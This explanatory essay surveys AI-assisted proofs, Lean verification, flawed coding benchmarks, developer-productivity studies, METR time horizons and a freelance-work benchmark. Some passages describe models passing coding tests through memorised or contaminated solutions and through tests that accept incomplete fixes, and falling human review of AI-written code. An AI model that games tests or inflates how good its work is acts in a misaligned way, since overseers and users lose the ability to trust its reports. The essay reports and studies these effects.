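Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In August, an Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. It failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from the previous proven minimum of 41.6 percent. РБК-Україна's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* reports that the employee had no specialist training in mathematics, and that the model ran for a day and a half, tried 650 ideas and used 60 sub-agents.

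According to TechSpot, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. But on 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes this as an important stepping stone.

Alpöge's proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To prove an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that had every solution as a zero repeated m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so the equation could have at most d/m solutions. This method doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers, because detecting repeated zeros requires calculus and whole numbers can't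 be differentiated.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a chain of transformations that replaces the repeated zeros, and Claude worked out that the chain's length had to be √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

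### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a theorem and its proof are both code, without a readable proof. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one starts from a = 2k and b = 2m, supplies the number k + m, and justifies a + b = 2(k + m) from the rules of arithmetic. A small program called the kernel then checks every step and rejects text that only looks like a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel follows literal logic, whereas the model that wrote the proof is statistical.

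Lean allows a refinement loop like those behind the high ARC scores. When a step is faulty, Lean returns an error message and the model revises the step, so no person has to read the attempts. Anthropic has disclosed little about how much of Claude's search for the proof used this loop.

Lean can't check whether the theorem stated in a file is the famous one, so people have to. Before any proof existed, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which people could compare with Alpöge's. A day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both his statement and his proof. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups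 confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

Later in November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff released a version with about 76,000 lines. Claude wrote all the code, with direction and advice from people. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* quotes Sernau describing the method, which was to expand every definition until the proof was one long argument, simplify that argument, and repackage the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. ITHome also reports that the final argument made up only 6.6 percent of the original code. The rest built the tools it required, many of which had never been in Mathlib.

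### A limit on every algorithm

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices is a sum of n products, so the textbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂7, or about 2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered it to 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Most experts thought it would be exactly 2, as IFLScience reported before the question was settled.

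OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. In October it published algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, and on 24 November it published a proof that no algorithm can have a lower one. The Russian site iXBT reports in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) that an arithmetic circuit for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million operations, compared with 100 million for n².

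Proving a lower bound means ruling out every faster algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, whereas finding a faster method takes only one good algorithm. Kasanmascheff writes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the number 2.25 than by a proof of any exponent above 2. The argument uses a different task, checking whether a list contains repeats. A matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 2.25 would provide identities for compressing many list-checking networks into one network smaller than the minimum possible size.

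OpenAI credits the papers to an unnamed internal model. The Lean version of the lower bound covers only circuits that don't use division. This restriction matters little, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't save multiplications in this kind of calculation, at least with infinite number systems such as the real numbers.

The paper also contained a result that OpenAI hadn't announced. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it while reading the paper. By their analysis, a general logic circuit that checks a list of n items for repeats needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive a, so the circuit must grow faster than the list. Researchers had been stuck on bounds of this kind since the early 1970s. Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone on OpenAI's team had recognized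 its significance before publication.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

Multiplying a vector by a square matrix usually changes its direction, but every square matrix of complex numbers maps at least one line into itself. In infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line. For example, the operator that turns the sequence (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …) has none, but it maps the set of all sequences that begin with 0 into itself. Mathematicians call such a set an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The question is whether every operator that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

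The answer, which Anthropic published on 2 December, is no. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace, and Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction. Claude started with larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces and operators on them that turn every vector into zero after enough repetitions. It then linked these spaces using small perturbations, so that the operators approached a limit in infinitely many dimensions. Applying the finished operator repeatedly to any nonzero vector gives results whose combinations come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space, so no smaller closed subspace can contain them all.

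Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof separately, passed it through three checkers and confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. The last check mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces decades earlier. Enflo had argued in a 2023 preprint that no counterexample exists in Hilbert spaces.

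### Copying, searching and recombining

A model can't copy a proof that doesn't exist, but someone has to check that none does. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. SoylentNews reports that the model had only found existing papers unknown to the person who runs the list. The same can't have happened with the Riemann hypothesis, because thousands of mathematicians would have welcomed a proof in an old journal. For the exponent of matrix multiplication, a system that repeated the prevailing opinion would have answered 2.

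In July, Alpöge had used a Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions have inverses. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, said the result hadn't changed his view of what AI can do, because there are a lot of polynomials and machines can easily check them all. This is a fair point about a formula that one can verify by direct calculation. It doesn't apply to the matrix bound, because trying out algorithms can never show that no better one exists. A search through candidates also couldn't have established that an infinite-dimensional operator has no invariant subspaces.

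A critic can still say that the models recombine known techniques. Alpöge's own account supports this, because he calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's and says he wanted to combine two quite different ideas. But much of human mathematics does the same. Others had proposed a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms, and Andrew Wiles proved enough of it to establish Fermat's Last Theorem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, on why his field prizes problems like the Riemann hypothesis. He said in March 2026, before the proof, that solving it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. By that standard, a sufficiently surprising recombination is enough.

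Researchers could test whether a model can invent a technique, rather than only recombine known ones, by training it only on texts from before the technique existed. For example, they could ask a model trained on mathematics up to 1820 which fifth-degree equations have solutions in terms of roots, and see whether it came up with anything like group theory. If models that were otherwise excellent at the mathematics of their period kept failing such tests, the critic would have a good case. There may be too little text from before 1820 to train a capable model, but techniques from recent decades would work as well.

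Another test is whether mathematicians take an idea from an AI proof and use it on unrelated problems, which is how they recognise originality in one another. An early candidate is the solution to a 60-year-old problem that Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training, found using ChatGPT. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the model used a method no human had thought of, and that experts believe it may have further uses. Most papers by human mathematicians would fail both tests. A critic who requires AI to pass them is comparing it with the most original mathematicians in history. Even if AI falls short of those mathematicians, that doesn't show that it can't reason.

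### Proofs that explain too little

Levine also wanted AI to answer "why?", and several mathematicians demanded the same after the Riemann proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that "why?" is the real question in mathematics, and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled", and Stanford's Brian Conrad found it outrageous that Alpöge had published a proof he didn't fully understand. None of these remarks suggests that Claude copied the proof.

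Blumberg had made a similar point about the Jacobian counterexample. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he imagines Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet that reads "Cancer can be cured". People would want to learn from the answer, not just have it. The comparison works better for a bare counterexample than for a proof, which does contain the reasons. But the reasons in Alpöge's proof are very hard to find. His attempt to write it out ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". ITHome estimates that the short version would take fewer than 1,300 pages at the same number of lines per page. Specialists could read that, although nobody had read the whole proof when Sernau released it.

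There is less evidence that AI can *ask* good questions. People posed all three problems, the earliest in 1859. But Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who saw the August result as a sign that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". Claude had failed at its assigned problem but made progress on a related one. The circuit bound in OpenAI's paper also went beyond the question about matrices, but two human readers had to point out that it was a major theorem, and a mathematician would have put it in the title if they had proved it.

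### Whether the advance will spread

Mathematics is probably the subject best suited to AI. The axioms, the earlier theorems and the problem itself are all written down. Nobody has to measure anything, handle an object or know how a particular hospital or office works, so these results are not evidence against Kelly's argument about missing inputs. Checking is also quick. An ordinary 12-core computer can build the short Riemann proof from scratch in one to two hours, whereas a trial of a new drug takes years and may still give an ambiguous result.

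Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, expects its progress in mathematics to spread to other fields. He wrote after the Riemann proof that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his forecast that November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. He now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it had advanced in mathematics.

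Others doubt that mathematical ability carries over so easily. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In a debate that Patel hosted in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

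Recent forecasts of AI progress in mathematics were far too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that 35 days before the proof, Tao had said the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". According to Understanding AI, expert forecasters had put the chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year at 10 percent. These errors are a reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will fail at some other abstract task with a reliable checker, but a much weaker reason to expect success at tasks without one.

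Much therefore depends on Yudkowsky's condition that one can "definitely test" the result. A model can learn from millions of attempts only if each test is quick, cheap and hard to game. AI research partly meets this condition. A training run ends in a measurable score, but large runs take weeks and many expensive chips. Wedding planning is harder to test, because each wedding provides only one test and the couple may disagree about how well it went.

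## Software that passes its tests and software that gets used

Software comes closest of any practical work to meeting Yudkowsky's condition, because a computer can test a program in seconds. If the models' success in mathematics carries over to anything people pay for, it should carry over to software first. But a test covers only what whoever wrote it thought of, and a program is worth little until someone uses it. Researchers have now measured AI-written code at several stages between passing tests and being used, so we can see where the gains shrink.

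### How SWE-bench works

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, dates from 2023. Its problems come from 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers work on shared code. Someone who finds a bug there describes it in an "issue". A programmer then writes a fix, or patch, and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project's code. The project's maintainers review the request and merge it if they are satisfied. SWE-bench reuses issues that people have already fixed in this way:

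1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix.
2. It writes a patch.
3. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which guards against new bugs.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

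Some of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. Announcements of new models routinely included scores on this set, called SWE-bench Verified. The top score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in about six months. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many tests were still faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch with a different function name fails. In another, the tests check all three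 bug fixes from the original pull request, but the model gets a description of only one bug.

The audit covered only hard problems, so it doesn't show that most of the benchmark is faulty. It found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84 percent, not far above the record at the time.

The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and exact fix from its ID number alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter that the issue doesn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

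One flaw raises the score and the other lowers it, and a score of 80 percent doesn't show how large either effect is. Memorised solutions help most on the unfair problems, where a model may need to know a name it couldn't work out.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose top score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited the benchmark, estimated that about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If the estimate is right, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 70 percent, so at least roughly 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because some tests accept incomplete fixes.

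These audits are good evidence that the scores are hard to interpret, but weak evidence that the models can't fix bugs, because a model that has seen an old solution may still be able to write a new one. Someone has to examine the patches to find out whether they are any good.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 issues. (An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a code editor.) The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

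The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68 percent. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds. METR therefore treated 68 percent as a perfect score, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would get 50 percent. Even on this more lenient scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed every test.

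Some of these patches didn't fix the bug, or broke other code in ways the tests missed. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which experienced contributors know but rarely write down. The mix of failures changed as the models improved. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures involved only code quality.

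METR made the comparison easier for the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, but harder by giving the agents only one attempt, whereas a human contributor reads the reviewer's comments and revises. METR says it isn't claiming a limit on what the agents could do, and that better instructions would probably fix many of the problems. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and none was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

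The measured gap may also be slightly too large, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in 35.5 percent of the hard problems it examined, and those flawed problems make up nearly a tenth of the whole benchmark. Maintainers would probably have accepted some of the patches that those tests rejected.

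METR's data are still the best direct evidence for the transfer claim in software. Half the patches that passed their tests weren't good enough to merge. The data also suggest that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but that result nearly disappears if you count only the models that were the best of their time.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

A patch that needs changes can still save time if fixing it is quicker than writing one from scratch. METR had already tested this in a well-known experiment. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task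 was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when programmers were allowed to use AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

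Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. Their projects were on average ten years old and more than a million lines long, and the programmers had a great deal of knowledge about them that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues expected different results on small new projects. In an earlier experiment, AI made programmers 56 percent faster at building a very basic web server.

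This result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a follow-up that August with 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial. The ten took 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include zero effect, and METR (2026) doesn't trust either estimate because the programmers had begun to avoid working without AI.

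Some developers refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Since the missing tasks were the ones people expected AI to help with most, METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured.

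The refusals show that people valued the tools, but they don't prove that the tools had started saving them time. The programmers in the first trial also felt faster when they were slower, and someone may prefer AI because it makes the work less tiring.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot had one task and can't show how either group would have done without AI, but it suggests that better models still save their users time.

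### Twice as many pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so this was close to a best case. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 at the end of the study period.

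Other things could have raised the numbers during that time, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. By this measure, AI raised output by about 46 percent. The increase was only about 12 percent when a developer first started, and grew with use. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. It is fairly clear that AI raised output, but not by how much. The researchers think the stricter methods understate an effect that builds up over time.

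The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, as a target like this encourages. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, and longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was 44 percent in code projects begun since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found among programmers working on old, complicated projects.

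The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones (reverts) didn't rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it can't rule out a slow one, since reverts don't capture service failures or code that will be hard to change later. People also reviewed less of the work. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

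*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review pull requests with traces of AI than those without. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46 percent for other code.

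### From code to users

Pull requests are still an internal measure that customers never see. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work beyond pull requests, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately.

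They distinguished between autocomplete, which suggests code as one types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, the small bundles of changes that programmers save as they work, by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the increase to 140 percent, and adding the independent ones took it to 180 percent. The increases were much smaller for finished software:

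| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The amount of code increased 17-fold, but the number of releases, the numbered versions of a program that people can install, rose only 30 percent. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, since AI can write ten lines where two would do. The gap between the 180 percent increase in commits and the 30 percent increase in releases is harder to dismiss.

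The researchers then looked at the Apple, Google and Chrome app stores and SourceForge, a site for free software. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, though barely on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share of them didn't reach even a modest audience.

Neither measure is perfect. Counting releases misses any features that developers may have added to each one. Total usage depends on how many hours people want to spend on apps, so an excellent new app may take users from an older one without raising the total. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

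### What the model can't do and what it has to wait for

Much of the loss has nothing to do with the quality of the code, so the 30 percent figure doesn't prove that AI coding is mostly show, as a critic could claim. Even a perfect programmer couldn't make people want more apps or help them discover a good one. Demirer and colleagues found that AI's code and the human work that follows it are strong complements. More code is a poor substitute for reviewing, merging and launching, so the slowest steps limit the output. This is an instance of the missing-inputs claim, although the missing input here is people's time and attention rather than an experiment.

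A patch that doesn't fix the bug or that breaks something else is a failure of the model. METR's maintainers found many such patches, at least in the work of agents from 2024 and 2025.

Review belongs partly to both categories. It looks like a human bottleneck because someone has to find time to read the finished code. But people read it because they can't yet rely on it, so a model that made fewer mistakes would need less review. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that better tools ease the constraint somewhat. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 percent, compared with 30 percent for all three kinds of tool. A company can also remove the bottleneck by reviewing less, as the one in He and colleagues' study largely did. This improves the output figures immediately, but any harm to the software may take years to appear.

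The four stages therefore support different parts of the critique. Maintainers' decisions are evidence about the models' work, while releases and app usage mostly reflect the circumstances around that work. A firm deciding whether to buy AI tools needs both kinds of evidence, but only maintainers' decisions help show whether the models can program well or merely imitate good programming.

### Kelly's missing exponential

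The main answer to Kelly's 2017 complaint that AI performance showed no exponential growth is the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced at METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

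P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of about GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest, so the horizon doesn't imply an even chance of success on every task of that length.

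These are the horizons that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists:

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Used in the first ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew from 30 seconds to 12 hours in a little over three years. That is between ten and eleven doublings, or about one every four months.

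The last value is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and didn't fail often enough for METR to tell where its ability ended. In May 2026 METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. It added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An outside estimate puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, but it is extrapolated from general capability scores, not measured by running the tasks.

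The growth trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more fundamentally that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small and biased sample. That is a good reason not to treat 12 hours as a fact about office work. It casts less doubt on the growth, because the same flaws affect old and new models alike, unless they are worse for the longer tasks.

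So Kelly's complaint no longer holds, since at least one measure of what AI can do has grown exponentially for years. But the growth depends partly on the choice of unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If each doubling is instead counted as one step in difficulty, progress looks steady rather than exponential, much as Kurzweil told Kelly. Both descriptions fit the same data, and the important thing in practice is how much useful work each step adds.

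Data from inside AI companies are the best available evidence of how agents perform on real work, and they show agents completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the time needed by someone new to the code, such as a recent hire. An expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside a company. Even a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

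Naam's 80 percent threshold also makes the agents look weaker than a 50 percent threshold would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is probably around two hours. Their success rate on these tasks had been 23 percent in March, and over the same months their rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Benchmarks exaggerate how capable the agents are, but their performance on real work is also improving quickly.

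The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that earlier in the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI required at least one human intervention.

METR's November update included some work that nobody can write hidden tests for. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers judged the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

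## Freelance projects and office work judged by human standards

METR's researchers had to judge the models' new evaluations themselves because nobody could write an automatic test for them. Similarly, in most office work, a client or manager decides whether a report, floor plan or advertisement is good enough, often by unwritten standards. If people learn things in their jobs that a model can't get from text, its lack of that knowledge should be apparent in this kind of work.

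### Knowledge that isn't in the training text

The missing-inputs claim covers knowledge of a trade or a workplace as well as experiments. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge *tacit*. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays up by steering along a curve that depends on speed and angle of lean, but hardly any cyclists know the formula, and memorising it wouldn't stop a beginner from falling off. A designer's sense that a page is too crowded seems similar.

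In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about knowledge that people can put into words but that is scattered and soon out of date. His example was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers would otherwise sail empty or half full. Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all such local knowledge in time to use it. A language model has the same difficulty, because its training text can't include what a client decided this morning.

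Local knowledge is easier to supply than tacit knowledge, since someone can put it in the prompt or give the model access to the files. Nobody can write tacit knowledge into a prompt, but a machine may still be able to acquire it. In 2014 the economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark to explain why computers had taken over routine tasks but not those that need judgement or common sense. Programmers had to write the rules for most software at the time, and they couldn't write rules that nobody could state. Neural networks learn from examples instead, and they can now recognise faces, a skill Polanyi also used to illustrate tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge therefore limits AI only where a skill leaves too little trace in the data for a network to learn it.

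### An engagement ring and 239 other projects

One way to test whether professional skills are like that is to give models jobs that clients have already paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI did this with the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the professionals' work took over 6,000 hours, an average of over 25 hours per project.

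An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with a professional's, and the project counts as automated if they think a paying client would accept the agent's version as at least as good.

One client wanted a new design for an existing engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone, which is a pointed oval, in place of the rectangular emerald-cut one. The agent had a photograph and a table of specifications, and it had to produce a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models, but that it still looked unprofessional up close because of the "low-effort rounded prong design". (Prongs are the small claws that hold the stone.)

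Jewellers often put V-shaped prongs on a marquise stone because its points chip easily. A client wouldn't think to mention this in a brief, but ordinary guides to engagement rings explain it, so it isn't tacit knowledge. If this was the problem with the prongs, the model failed to apply something its training text almost certainly contained.

### From six projects to about a hundred

The first results came out in October 2025. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8 percent. Scores have risen quickly since then. The last four in this table come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the right-hand column converts each percentage into projects:

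| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
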